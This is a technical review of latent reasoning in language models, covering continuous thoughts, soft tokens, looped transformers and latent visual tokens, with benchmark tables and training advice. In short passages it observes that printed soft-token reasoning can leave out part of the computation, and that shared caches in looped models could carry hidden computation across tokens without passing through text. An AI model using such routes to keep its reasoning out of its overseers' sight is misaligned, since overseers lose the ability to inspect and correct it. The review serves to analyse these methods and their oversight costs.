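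Trained with CODI, GPT-2 did as well on arithmetic with six vectors as with written steps, so Coconut's lower accuracy on GSM8K wasn't an unavoidable result of reasoning in vectors. CODI also had no curriculum, which suggests that guidance from written chains doesn't have to come in stages, though it still seems to be essential. The larger Llama model, however, scored six points lower with vectors than with its written chain, and it also did worse with vectors on all three further sets of arithmetic problems.

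CODI produces the same thoughts every time it is given the same problem, so a developer can't sample several solutions and choose the most common answer. During training, the error signal reaches the first thought only after passing back through all the later ones, which could become a serious problem with longer chains. Both CODI and Coconut were most accurate with six thoughts, probably because few of the training problems need more than six steps.

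### Blending words

An ordinary model can't use Coconut's vectors without training. In *Soft Thinking*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) fed QwQ-32B its own hidden states without training it to use them. It solved no problems on the 2024 AIME or on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and always kept generating until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. They attribute this to a mismatch between the model's outputs and the inputs it expects. Small models often use the same table of numbers to read tokens and to score them, which keeps inputs and outputs roughly aligned, but models above about 7 billion parameters usually have separate tables.

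Soft tokens keep the input close to what the model knows. If p(k) is the probability of token k and e(k) is its embedding, the next input is

soft token = Σ p(k) × e(k), summed over the vocabulary

Suppose that the pen calculation has reached "17 ×" and the model gives 60% to "20", 30% to "4" and the rest to other tokens. In practice, the system keeps only the most likely candidates and rescales their probabilities. Keeping two gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3. If the embedding of "20" were (1.0, 0.2) and that of "4" were (0.1, 0.8), the soft token would be

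2/3 × (1.0, 0.2) + 1/3 × (0.1, 0.8) = (0.7, 0.4)

The hope is that the model will pursue both ways of starting the sum.

Zhang and colleagues use soft tokens during the reasoning and switch to ordinary tokens for the answer when the end-of-reasoning marker becomes the most likely token. They also add a rule called Cold Stop, which ends the reasoning once the entropy of the next-token probabilities has stayed below a threshold for a set number of steps. Without this rule, the model sometimes got stuck in a loop because soft tokens were unfamiliar inputs.

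They tested three reasoning models with 32 to 70 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.5 points on four mathematics and science benchmarks and by 0.5 to 0.9 points on three programming benchmarks. Correct answers took 11.6% to 22.4% fewer tokens.

Much of the improvement may come from Cold Stop. This is how QwQ-32B did with and without it:

| Method | 2024 AIME | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
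| Written chain | 76.9% | 62.0% |
| Soft Thinking without Cold Stop | 73.3% | 57.0% |
| Soft Thinking with Cold Stop | 83.3% | 62.7% |

Without the stopping rule, Cold Stop, soft tokens did worse than ordinary ones. The researchers didn't report what Cold Stop would do for a written chain, which can also run on too long. They tried several thresholds and numbers of candidate tokens and published the best combination, which favours the method slightly because the written chain had no such settings to tune.

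### Models mostly follow the top word

In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested soft tokens on three 32-billion-parameter models and found no benefit. The table gives the average over eight benchmarks. "Greedy" means always choosing the most likely token.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy | Soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
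| QwQ-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 80.1% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% |

QwQ-32B's soft-token scores on the 2024 AIME (76.7%) and LiveCodeBench (57.7%) were closer to the scores Zhang and colleagues got without Cold Stop than to their scores with it, so this stopping rule probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies.

To find out what the model does with a blend, Wu and colleagues ran single steps three times: with the full soft token, with only its top word, and with only the runner-up. Over nearly a million steps, the predictions from the blend were almost the same as those from the top word and usually very different from those from the runner-up. This is largely to be expected, because at most steps the top word has nearly all the probability, so the blend differs little from it.

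A second experiment addresses that objection. The researchers picked steps where the two most probable words would send the reasoning in different directions, and set their weights to 60% and 40% by hand. They then applied the model's output layer to the hidden states at intermediate layers to see which continuations were most probable at each one. Over the first two or three layers, continuations of both words became more probable. In later layers, continuations of the higher-weighted word dominated and those of the other word became less probable. The model seems to prune the second branch within a single forward pass.

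If so, plain soft tokens amount to greedy generation with extra arithmetic. The model follows its most probable word, becomes more confident in that direction and follows it again. Models not trained on blends apparently don't carry out the parallel search in Zhu and colleagues' proof, which relies on weights chosen to treat every place in the vector equally.

Plain soft tokens are also easier to read than they first appear. Zhang and colleagues print the top word at each step, and the result looks like a normal, fairly concise solution. That printout is a fair record of the reasoning only while the model doesn't use the other words in each soft token. If it were trained to use them, the printout would leave out part of the reasoning.

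### Adding randomness

Wu and colleagues restore some of the variety of ordinary sampling by adding noise to the weights. Their best method, the Gumbel-Softmax trick, draws a random number g_i for each candidate token and computes its new weight as

y_i = exp((g_i + log p_i)/τ) / Σ exp((g_k + log p_k)/τ)

where τ sets how soft the result is. In the pen example, the weights were 2/3 for "20" and 1/3 for "4". If the random numbers are 0.1 and 1.2 and τ is 0.5, the new weights are about 0.31 and 0.69, and "4" takes the lead. On another draw, "20" would keep it.

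The researchers report that this method beat both plain soft tokens and ordinary sampling across the eight benchmarks. But as τ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary sampling, because one token gets all the weight and each token is chosen in proportion to its probability. Most of the improvement over plain soft tokens could therefore come from restoring randomness, and only the margin over ordinary sampling can count as a benefit of blending.

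Randomness matters even more for reinforcement learning, which depends on comparing different attempts at the same problem. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) points out that the context fully determines plain soft tokens, so every attempt follows the same path. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) adds Gumbel noise to make the attempts differ. It also warns that reasoning can degrade or become repetitive when the model receives unfamiliar blends.

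*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) instead adds noise directly to the blended embedding. It trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters to reason in chains of hundreds of soft tokens, without written solutions to imitate. On mathematics problems, these models matched models trained on ordinary tokens when given one attempt per problem, and did better when given 32 attempts and only one had to be right. This suggests that their solutions were more varied.

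The best results came from training with soft tokens and then generating ordinary ones. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) takes the same approach, using blends of tokens during training to encourage exploration and ordinary ones afterwards. A model trained this way writes a normal chain of thought and runs without special software. The strongest evidence for soft tokens therefore supports using them in training, and gives little reason to let a deployed model reason in them.

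### What has scaled and what has not

The studies differ greatly in how far they pushed each method.

| Method | Largest model | Hardest tasks | Latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 8 billion parameters | School mathematics, logic puzzles | About 6 |
| CODI | 3 billion | School mathematics | 6 |
| Predicted movements (Kumar and colleagues) | 1.7 billion | Competition mathematics | Up to 100, followed by text |
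| Soft tokens with reinforcement learning | 8 billion | Competition mathematics | Hundreds |
| Soft tokens without training | 70 billion | Competition mathematics, programming | Thousands |

The methods that stay closest to written language have made the most progress. Methods that replace the whole chain of thought with hidden states have been limited to small models, easy problems and a handful of steps. GSM8K is an easy benchmark, since QwQ-32B already scores about 97% on it with a written chain.

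Coconut has helped larger models less. Hao and colleagues found that it raised the GSM8K score of Llama 3.2-3B from 26.0% without a chain of thought to 31.7%, but that of Llama 3-8B only from 42.2% to 43.6%. They suggest that larger models' extensive training on language makes the switch to vectors harder. The Llama runs were also less thorough than the GPT-2 runs, using one vector per step instead of two and a single pass through the data at each later stage.

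In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) compared several methods on GSM8K at three model sizes. One of the additions they tested, SIM-CoT, uses a second model during training to reconstruct each written step from its vector.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million) | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 42.7% | 58.4% | 71.5% |
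| CODI | 42.0% | 52.7% | 60.8% |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
| LOTUS | 44.1% | 57.3% | 70.0% |
| Answers only | 19.1% | 28.8% | 38.3% |

CODI's accuracy rises with model size, but accuracy with a written chain of thought rises faster. With GPT-2, CODI recovers 97% of the accuracy gained by writing out the chain instead of answering directly. That share falls to 81% with the 1-billion-parameter model and 68% with the 3-billion-parameter one. If the trend continued, CODI would be of little use for frontier models, though three sizes are too few to extrapolate from confidently.

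It is hard to increase the number of continuous thoughts because training is slow. When a model learns from a written chain, all the tokens are already available, so it can process every position in one pass, predicting each token from the correct ones before it. With continuous thoughts, the input at each position is the hidden state from the previous position, which the model has to compute first. These vectors can't be prepared in advance because they change whenever the weights change. A chain of n thoughts therefore takes n + 1 passes for every training example. The key-value cache avoids repeated computation, but the passes still have to run one after another.

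Longer chains also make training less stable. When Hao and colleagues raised the number of vectors per step from two to three, the training loss jumped when the stage changed, and accuracy fell slightly and varied more between runs. They suggest adding vectors one at a time.

Reinforcement learning with soft tokens avoids part of the difficulty. The model has to generate its attempts one step at a time anyway, and once the software has recorded the noisy vectors, training can presumably process them in parallel like ordinary tokens. This may be why *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* could reach hundreds of steps with little extra computation.

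Kumar and colleagues use another shortcut, which needs only two training passes however long the chain is. In the first pass, the model processes the written chain, and a small added layer predicts the difference between each token's embedding and the next one's, at every position at once. They then replace the embeddings in the chain with these predictions and run the model again. During training, each prediction starts from a correct token, but in use each one builds on earlier predictions, so errors can accumulate that the model hasn't been trained to correct.

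Fan, Svete and Lee propose LOTUS, which refines 150 vectors in parallel instead of producing them one after another. It arranges the vectors in six blocks of 25 and passes them all through the same layers six times. At 3 billion parameters, LOTUS comes within 1.5 points of the written chain's accuracy and cuts reasoning time per problem from 339 to 133 milliseconds. With chains in full sentences, both methods reach about 68% accuracy, and LOTUS cuts reasoning time from 964 to 141 milliseconds.

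Each LOTUS vector has a specific target, the token at the matching place in the written chain. When Fan and colleagues removed these targets and trained on the answer alone, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. Cutting each block from 25 vectors to one reduced accuracy to 49.7%. LOTUS, the method that scales best so far, gives up much of the intended compression because it uses more vectors than a terse chain has tokens. It is fast because it processes them in parallel. It also needs a written solution for every training problem, broken into steps that fit the blocks.

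## Running the same layers several times

A recurrent-depth model, or looped model, runs every token through some of its layers more than once, which builds in the kind of repetition that LOTUS uses. Unlike Coconut and CODI, it doesn't need written solutions to imitate, because it can learn from ordinary text by predicting the next token.

### Counting layer steps

Most looped models have three parts. A few input layers turn the tokens into hidden states, a core of shared layers processes those states repeatedly, and a few output layers turn the result into probabilities. Astral Codex Ten gives an example with four layers in which the middle two run three times. The data go through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, which makes eight layer steps:

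input layers + loops × core layers + output layers = 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 = 8

The model stores the weights of four layers but does the arithmetic of eight.

All eight steps happen at one position, before the model produces a token, whereas each continuous thought takes up a position of its own. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that Coconut's context therefore grows with each latent token, while extra loops don't lengthen a model's context. A looped model can still write a full chain of thought, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly does, with the loops adding computation between written tokens.

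Running the layers of the four-layer example twice doubles its opaque depth from four steps to eight, the same as in a model with eight separate layers. A 100-layer model looped ten times would be as opaque as a 1,000-layer model.

### What loops can simulate

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) that a looped transformer can reproduce m steps of another transformer's chain of thought with m loops. The looped model needs a few extra layers, slightly longer vectors and m blank tokens after the question. Each loop fills in one more blank. Attention retrieves the previous position's output, and a small network converts it into the embedding of the token the original model would have generated.

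This construction doesn't reduce the sequential work, because each loop runs about as many layers as generating a written token would. It also doesn't show that training would produce the right weights, and most looped language models have no blank tokens to fill.

Loops have a clearer advantage on problems whose steps can be combined. In He and colleagues' rotation task, a written chain records the orientation after every rotation, but Saunshi and colleagues proved that a single layer can combine n rotations in about log₂n loops, so about seven loops are enough for 128 rotations.

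They also prove that one layer looped L times can imitate any transformer with L layers. But the single layer has to contain all the different layers it imitates, so if the original has R distinct layers, the looped one needs R times as many attention heads and a correspondingly wider feedforward network. Looping therefore saves parameters only when the model can usefully repeat the same operation.

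In one such case, Saunshi and colleagues trained small models to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing any steps. On sums of 32 numbers, a one-layer model scored 0%, one layer looped 12 times scored 99.6%, and a model with 12 separate layers scored 100%.

### A model trained with random numbers of loops

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters on about 800 billion tokens, with a heavy share of code and mathematics. It has two input layers, a core of four and two output layers. With P, R and C standing for these three parts, the model computes

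e = P(x)

s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)), for i from 1 to r

probabilities = C(s_r)

where x is the input text, r is the number of loops and s_0 is random noise. The core receives e again in every loop, because otherwise the result would depend only on the starting state. At 32 loops, the data go through 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layer steps.

During training, the researchers drew the number of loops at random, with an average of about 32. Most draws were below the average and a few were far above it. This prepares the model to work with whatever number of loops the user later chooses. To save memory, the researchers sent the error signal back through only the last eight loops.

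The table shows how accuracy on three multiple-choice tests changes with the number of loops in use. Guessing would give 25%.

| Loops | ARC-Easy (school science) | SciQ (science facts) | MMLU (many academic subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 47.1% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 84.8% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 91.5% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 93.6% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 93.5% | 31.4% |

On GSM8K, where the model also wrote out its steps, it solved no problems with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32, depending on how strictly the experimenters matched the answers. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, the paper reports a jump from 48.7% at 16 loops to 65.2% at 32, although elsewhere it reports near-peak performance at eight. The two scores probably use different scoring rules.

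How soon accuracy levels off also depends on the prompt. On the harder ARC questions, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, after about 20 with one worked example added, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

The paper's best-known claim is that looping can raise the model's computation to the equivalent of up to 50 billion parameters. This figure describes how much arithmetic the model does, but is easy to misread as a measure of its ability. On standard tests, the model performed about as well as the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, though it scored much higher on mathematics.

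Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that ran the core only once. After 180 billion tokens, it scored about 2% on GSM8K, compared with 10% for the looped model. But the looped model used 132 layer steps per token and the single-pass version used eight, so the comparison can't show whether separate layers would have made better use of the same computation.

### Ouro

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Ouro, the largest open test of looping. Its two models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. They loop their whole stack of 24 or 48 layers four times, rather than a separate core, for 96 or 192 layer steps per token.

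Ouro can also stop early. After each loop, a small gate computes λ, the probability of stopping there if the model hasn't stopped already. The probability of having stopped by loop n is

1 − (1 − λ_1) × (1 − λ_2) × … × (1 − λ_n)

and the model stops at the first loop where this reaches a threshold set by the developer. Suppose that the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops. The cumulative probabilities are 20%, 60% and 84%, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the model after two loops and a threshold of 0.8 after three.

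Without a correction, training would push the gate towards always using the last loop. Later loops predict text better, so they get more weight in training, which improves them further. Zhu and colleagues counter this by rewarding the gate for spreading its probability over the loops. In a second stage, they freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue only where another loop reduces the prediction loss by more than about 0.005.

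On MMLU, the trained gate scored about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67.4% for always using four. A much simpler rule, stopping when the hidden state barely changes, scored within one or two points of the gate at moderate compute budgets. Variable depth also caused problems in reinforcement learning, because the fast software for generating practice answers requires every token to follow the same path. Training with a fixed four loops avoided these problems but did not improve results either.

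The table compares the base models with ordinary models about three times their size.

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3-4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4% | 73.2% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 71.0% | 71.0% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
| GSM8K | 78.9% | 72.9% | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| MATH-500 | 82.4% | 59.6% | 90.9% | 62.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 84.8% |

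Ouro needs far fewer parameters for this level of performance but no less arithmetic, since four loops through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much computation per token as one pass through 5.6 billion. Its large lead on MATH-500 probably comes partly from its training data, which included many worked solutions in the later stages. After further training on long written reasoning, the 2.6B model scored 64.7% on the 2024 AIME and 50.3% on the 2025 exam, while Qwen3-8B scored 73.0% and 66.7%.

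### Loops or more layers

Running the same layers again reuses existing weights, whereas adding separate layers provides new weights that can store knowledge. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training small models to memorise invented biographies containing details such as birth date, university and employer. The models stored about two bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times.

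Looping helped models much more with using stored knowledge. In another experiment, models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions directly, using remainders after division by 23. On the longest expressions, three layers looped four times scored 92%, compared with 35% for 12 separate layers and 11% for three layers run once.

Saunshi and colleagues found a similar split in language models trained on 250 billion tokens of text. The models in the first three rows below all use 24 layer steps.

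| Model | Answering from memory | Mathematics word problems | Tracking variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 11.2% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 9.3% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 4 layers, looped six times | 6.7% | 24.8% | 56.9% |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.2% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 4 layers, run once | 1.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |

The four-layer looped model was better than the 24-layer one at tracking variables, as in "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", but it remembered far less. Accuracy kept improving with more loops, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the depth, so each doubling of the depth added about the same gain but took twice as much extra computation as the previous doubling.

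In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) compared repeating a block of layers with using separate blocks. They trained 116 small models, all with about 20 layer steps, and measured how well each predicted text. Running a block r times helped about as much as having r^0.46 separate blocks. In the four-layer example, running the two core layers three times would therefore be equivalent to having about 3.3 separate layers. The whole model would be equivalent to about 5.3 layers but take as much compute to run as eight. In one of their comparisons, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicted text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

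The exponent depends on how the developer trains the loops. It fell to 0.38 when the error signal went back through only the later loops, a shortcut that Geiping and colleagues also used. It rose to 0.65 when two parallel streams of hidden states carried information between loops. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on mathematics or simple reasoning tasks, perhaps because their models were too small. So it is still uncertain how much of the reasoning advantage remains when both kinds of model use the same amount of computation.

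In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) found that looping improved their models even with equal training computation. This is compatible with the result above because they fixed the number of parameters and compared using extra computation for loops with using it to train on more text. For a model with 140 million parameters, the best average number of loops rose from two to ten as training computation grew 64-fold. With the most computation, the looped model averaged 16.2 on a set of language benchmarks, compared with 15.0 for the same model without loops. With the least, it did slightly worse. Loops therefore make sense when memory limits the size of the model, for instance on a phone. A developer with room for more layers is usually better off adding them first, especially if the model has to store many facts.

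Even the memory saving can disappear in long conversations. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that standard software keeps a separate key-value cache for every loop, and that each extra loop lengthens the wait for a token. Zhu and colleagues cut Ouro's cache to a quarter of its size during text generation by keeping only the last loop's entries, though the model still needed all four caches while reading the prompt. GSM8K accuracy stayed at 78.9%, and MATH-500 accuracy fell from 82.4% to 80.4%. Keeping only the first loop's entries instead reduced GSM8K accuracy to 18.7%.

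This shortcut could also make oversight harder. With a separate cache for each loop, the first loop at a new token can read only what earlier tokens computed in their first loop. With a shared cache, it can read results from their last loop, so a long calculation could continue from token to token without passing through text. Ouro wasn't trained with a shared cache and may make little use of this route, but a model trained with one might use it more. Geiping and colleagues opened a similar route by starting each token's loops from the previous token's final state instead of from noise, which saved one or two loops per token.

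### Looping over a hidden workspace

Fan and colleagues found that LOTUS, which replaces the written chain with loops, also performs well on problems unlike its training data. At 3 billion parameters, it averaged 63.9% on three other sets of arithmetic problems, compared with 62.1% for the written chain. The lead came mostly from the easier problems, and on the hardest set LOTUS scored 16% and the written chain 17%.

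This result depends on the loops. Separate models trained with two, four and six loops scored 14.6%, 52.6% and 70.0% on GSM8K, although all of them refined 150 vectors. Since 99% of GSM8K solutions have at most six steps, the experiment shows little about how many loops a longer problem would need.

*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* also refines a fixed set of vectors together, but doesn't match each one to a written token. It first compresses the whole written solution into a few vectors, then trains the looped model to produce them, so the model might need fewer vectors than the solution has words.

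### Finding the useful number of loops

Running a finished model with more loops than it had in training rarely helps. Ouro's training ended with four loops and LOTUS used six.

| Loops in use | Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | Ouro 2.6B with written reasoning, 2024 AIME | LOTUS 3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 3.0% | 22.7% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 52.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 70.3% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 64.7% | 63.5% |
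| 5 | 66.6% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 56.3% | 70.0% |
| 7 | 65.3% | 49.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 39.0% | not tested |

Running too many loops lowered scores much more on the AIME than on MMLU. A likely reason is that an MMLU answer takes a single prediction, while an AIME solution requires writing thousands of tokens, and a slight loss of quality at each token adds up.

Prairie and colleagues fitted a formula to this levelling off. If μ is the average number of loops in training, the prediction loss after T loops is approximately

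loss = floor + Z × exp(−z × T/μ)

where Z and z are fitted constants and the floor depends on the model's training. Because T appears only as a fraction of μ, a model trained with twice as many loops needs twice as many in use to get equally close to its floor. Training with more loops can therefore lower the floor but make the model slower.

A developer can choose the number of loops by running the model on a sample of the intended task at every loop count up to slightly above the trained one, then taking the smallest count at which accuracy has levelled off. The prompts should be of realistic length, and the model should write its usual chain of thought. For the 2.6B Ouro model on the AIME, this method would have led to three loops, which use less compute and give higher accuracy than the default four.

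Choosing the number of loops for training takes more computation, because it requires training several small trial models with different loop counts and the same computing budget. It may be safer to train with too many loops than too few. The LOTUS model trained with six loops scored 40.0% when stopped after two, compared with 14.6% for the model trained with two.

### Signs of unstable training

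Looping the same weights can amplify a small fault many times. Prairie and colleagues describe the update from one loop to the next as

h_(t+1) = A × h_t + B × e + (the contribution of the transformer layers)

where h_t is the hidden state after t loops, e is the embedded input, and A and B are matrices that the model learns. If A were a single number, 1.1, it would multiply the old state by about 21 over 32 loops. At 0.9, the old state would fade to about 3% of its size. For a matrix, the corresponding number is the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. In the runs that failed, it had reached 1 or more.

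*Parcae* constrains A so that this value stays below 1. The constrained model trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, up to 0.001, while the unconstrained one trained successfully only at the lowest, 0.0002. The model's starting weights can also cause growth. *Loop-μP* (2026) found that hidden states stay at a normal size in a model with N loops only if each layer's contribution is scaled by 1/N. For separate layers, scaling by 1/√N is enough, presumably because their random contributions partly cancel, whereas a repeated layer's contributions point in much the same direction each time.

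Some failures may not show up in the loss curve, so it helps to also track the hidden states and regularly test the model with one loop and with many.

| Sign | Likely problem | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden state grows with each loop, and the loss spikes or diverges | The core amplifies its own output | Constrained A and normalised the input to the loop |
| Every token has nearly the same hidden state, and the loss stops falling | Repeated mixing has erased the differences between tokens | Changed the normalisation and the way the input enters the core |
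| The loss falls, but 32 loops do no better than one | The core ignores the state from the previous loop | Normalised the state inside every layer and cut the learning rate |
| The loss spikes and the gradients swing back and forth | Small errors in the training signal build up across loops | Reduced the loops from eight to four and enlarged the batches |

Geiping and colleagues ran into the second and third problems in their first two attempts to train the 3.5-billion-parameter model, although every normalisation scheme had worked in their small trials. The third problem is the easiest to overlook because the model appears to train normally while the extra loops contribute nothing.

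## Reasoning with latent visual tokens

The methods described so far work on problems stated in words, but a vision-language model also accepts images. Its vision encoder divides an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, and these vectors enter the language model alongside the embeddings of the question. The model still produces only text, so it has to put anything it works out about the image into words. Latent visual tokens let it continue reasoning in vectors instead.

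### Mental imagery and Mirage

*Machine Mental Imagery* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) borrows the idea from psychology that mental images are rough sketches containing only what a person needs. Someone looking for lost keys, for example, recalls the edge of a shelf and not the whole room. Its method, Mirage, has a model produce a few vectors that represent such a sketch, without generating an image.

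At inference, Mirage works much like Coconut, except that the model can start its latent steps partway through its text by producing a special token. It returns to text after a fixed number of steps, k. Training differs because an image can supply a target for the latent vectors.

In one task, the model plans a route through a maze. It sees a grid of ice with holes and lists the moves that take a player safely to the goal. In one training example, the answer is "right, down, down, down". The developer prepares and trains on this example as follows.

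1. Software draws the correct route on the map as a red arrow. The result is the helper image.
2. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives the maze, the answer and the helper image, and writes an explanation with a placeholder for the image. Here it explains that moving right avoids the hole directly below the start, and then justifies each move down.
3. The helper image goes through the model's vision encoder, and average pooling reduces the patch vectors to k vectors, ê_1 to ê_k. With 256 patches and k = 4, for instance, each pooled vector would average 64 patches.
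4. In the first training stage, the model learns to write the explanation and to produce the pooled vectors at the placeholder.
5. In the second stage, the pooled vectors disappear and the model uses its own.
6. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the correct format.

The first stage combines two losses. If h_j is the hidden state that the model produces for vector j, and the cosine loss takes its usual form, they are

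L_visual = Σ (1 − cos(ê_j, h_j)), summed over the k vectors

L_text = −Σ log P(w_i | image, question and everything before w_i), summed over the words w_i of the explanation and answer

L_1 = L_visual + γ × L_text

The cosine is 1 whenever two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, so the first loss ignores length. The main text sets γ to 0.1. The appendix instead multiplies the visual loss by γ, and gives its value once as 0.1 and once as 10. A weight of 10 on the visual loss would give the losses the same relative weights as the main text's formula.

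During the first stage, the model receives the correct pooled vectors as input, regardless of what it predicted. The second stage keeps only L_text, and the error signal flows back from the later words into the vectors the model generated.

In the maze example, the placeholder comes after the explanation of all four moves and just before the answer, when the whole route is already in the text. If most of the maze examples look like this one, training on them does little to teach the model to use the vectors.

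### What Mirage gained

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with k = 4. They used about 1,000 problems per task for the first two stages and another 2,000 for reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on 400 test mazes and on a related task, which is to predict whether a given list of moves ends at the goal, in a hole or on safe ice.

| Training | Planning a route | Predicting the outcome |
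|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 32% |
| Answers only | 72% | 83% |
| Answers only, with latent tokens | 76% | 86% |
| Written reasoning | 47% | 84% |
| Written reasoning, with latent tokens | 58% | 87% |
| Written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 51% | 85% |
| Written reasoning with latent tokens, then reinforcement learning | 60% | 89% |
| Anole (generates images) | 1% | 52% |
| MVoT (generates images) | 11% | 61% |

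In the best-known result, latent tokens raised route-planning accuracy from 47% to 58% in a model trained with written reasoning. But a model trained on answers alone scored 72%, so the written reasoning lowered accuracy more than the latent tokens raised it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the task depends more on perception than on reasoning in words, and that the 32B model's explanations contained mistakes. Adding latent tokens to answer-only training raised accuracy by four points, but that is 16 mazes out of 400 and could easily be chance.

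Mirage also had more training. On the outcome task, its two stages took about 10.7 hours on one GPU, compared with 5.5 hours for written reasoning. It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the vectors without a text-only model trained for as long.

On the other tasks, Mirage beat the best alternative by one or two points, scoring 88% against 87% on jigsaws, 77% against 75% on geometry, and 72% against 71% on spatial questions about real scenes. The lead was larger with a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 64% on the real scenes with Mirage and 55% when trained on answers.

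Removing either stage lowered the maze score. Training with only the second stage, in which the model never sees a helper image, gave 52% accuracy, so about half of the 11-point gain doesn't depend on visual targets. Training with only the first stage gave 21%. Yang and colleagues think this score is low because matching the image vectors takes capacity away from answering the question. Another likely cause is that the model always receives correct vectors as input during the first stage, but has to rely on its own when it is used.

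Accuracy on the outcome task stayed between 86% and 88% with two to six vectors but fell to 75% with eight. The researchers suspect that errors build up over longer runs of vectors, as they can in text models.

When Yang and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model the real helper image, accuracy was close to 100% on both tasks. They treat this as the level Mirage could reach if its vectors held everything in the image. For route planning, though, the red arrow in the helper image is the answer, so the result shows that the model can read an arrow. A model would have to solve the maze before it could produce vectors equivalent to that arrow.

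### Drawing the picture instead

Anole and MVoT can generate actual images as well as text, and MVoT draws the state of the map after each move. Both did far worse than Mirage when trained on the same 1,000 problems, and Anole rarely gave a valid route. Yang and colleagues argue that learning to produce pixels interferes with learning to reason.

The amount of training data explains much of the gap. MVoT's published score on the outcome task, from training on 6,846 examples, was much higher and only two points below Mirage's. The models also differ in more than their use of images, because Qwen2.5-VL can't generate them. The comparison therefore supports the narrower claim that latent tokens need fewer training examples and no image decoder.

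### What supervises the vectors

Making a helper image for every training problem is expensive, and later methods look for cheaper or richer targets.

| Method | What the latent tokens learn from | What the training data must include |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage | Averaged patches of a helper image | A helper image and an explanation |
| LVR | The patches inside a marked region of the original image | A box around the relevant region |
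| Monet | The hidden states of a teacher model that can see helper images | Helper images and explanations |
| CoLT | The written steps of a chain of thought | Written reasoning, but no extra images |

In *Latent Visual Reasoning* (LVR), Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reproduce the vectors of the image patches that matter for a question, using the mean squared distance between each hidden state and the corresponding patch vector as the loss. On V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in large images, LVR scored 81.7%, compared with 79.1% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. On MMVP, which uses pairs of images that look alike, LVR scored 71.7% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 65.7%.

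The second lead may reflect a weak baseline. In *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, Park, Jung and Kang (2026) also fine-tuned the model on this dataset and got 74.7% on MMVP, while LVR scored 71.0%. On V*, the two scored within a point.

Monet first fine-tunes a teacher model on explanations that include the helper images, as Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) describe in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*. A student model then learns to produce hidden states similar to the teacher's without the images. Unlike Mirage and LVR, Monet feeds the student its own vectors throughout training, so training resembles inference. A final round of reinforcement learning adjusts the vectors as well as the text. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 67.6% for Monet on four benchmarks, compared with 66.9% for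 fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without latent tokens.

*CoLT* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses no visual targets. Its model produces three vectors before it answers. During training, a small language model has to write the next reasoning step from each vector, so the vector must carry information about that step. A second loss compares each vector with the small model's hidden state after it reads the previous step, and a third makes each vector predictable from the one before. The small model is not needed after training.

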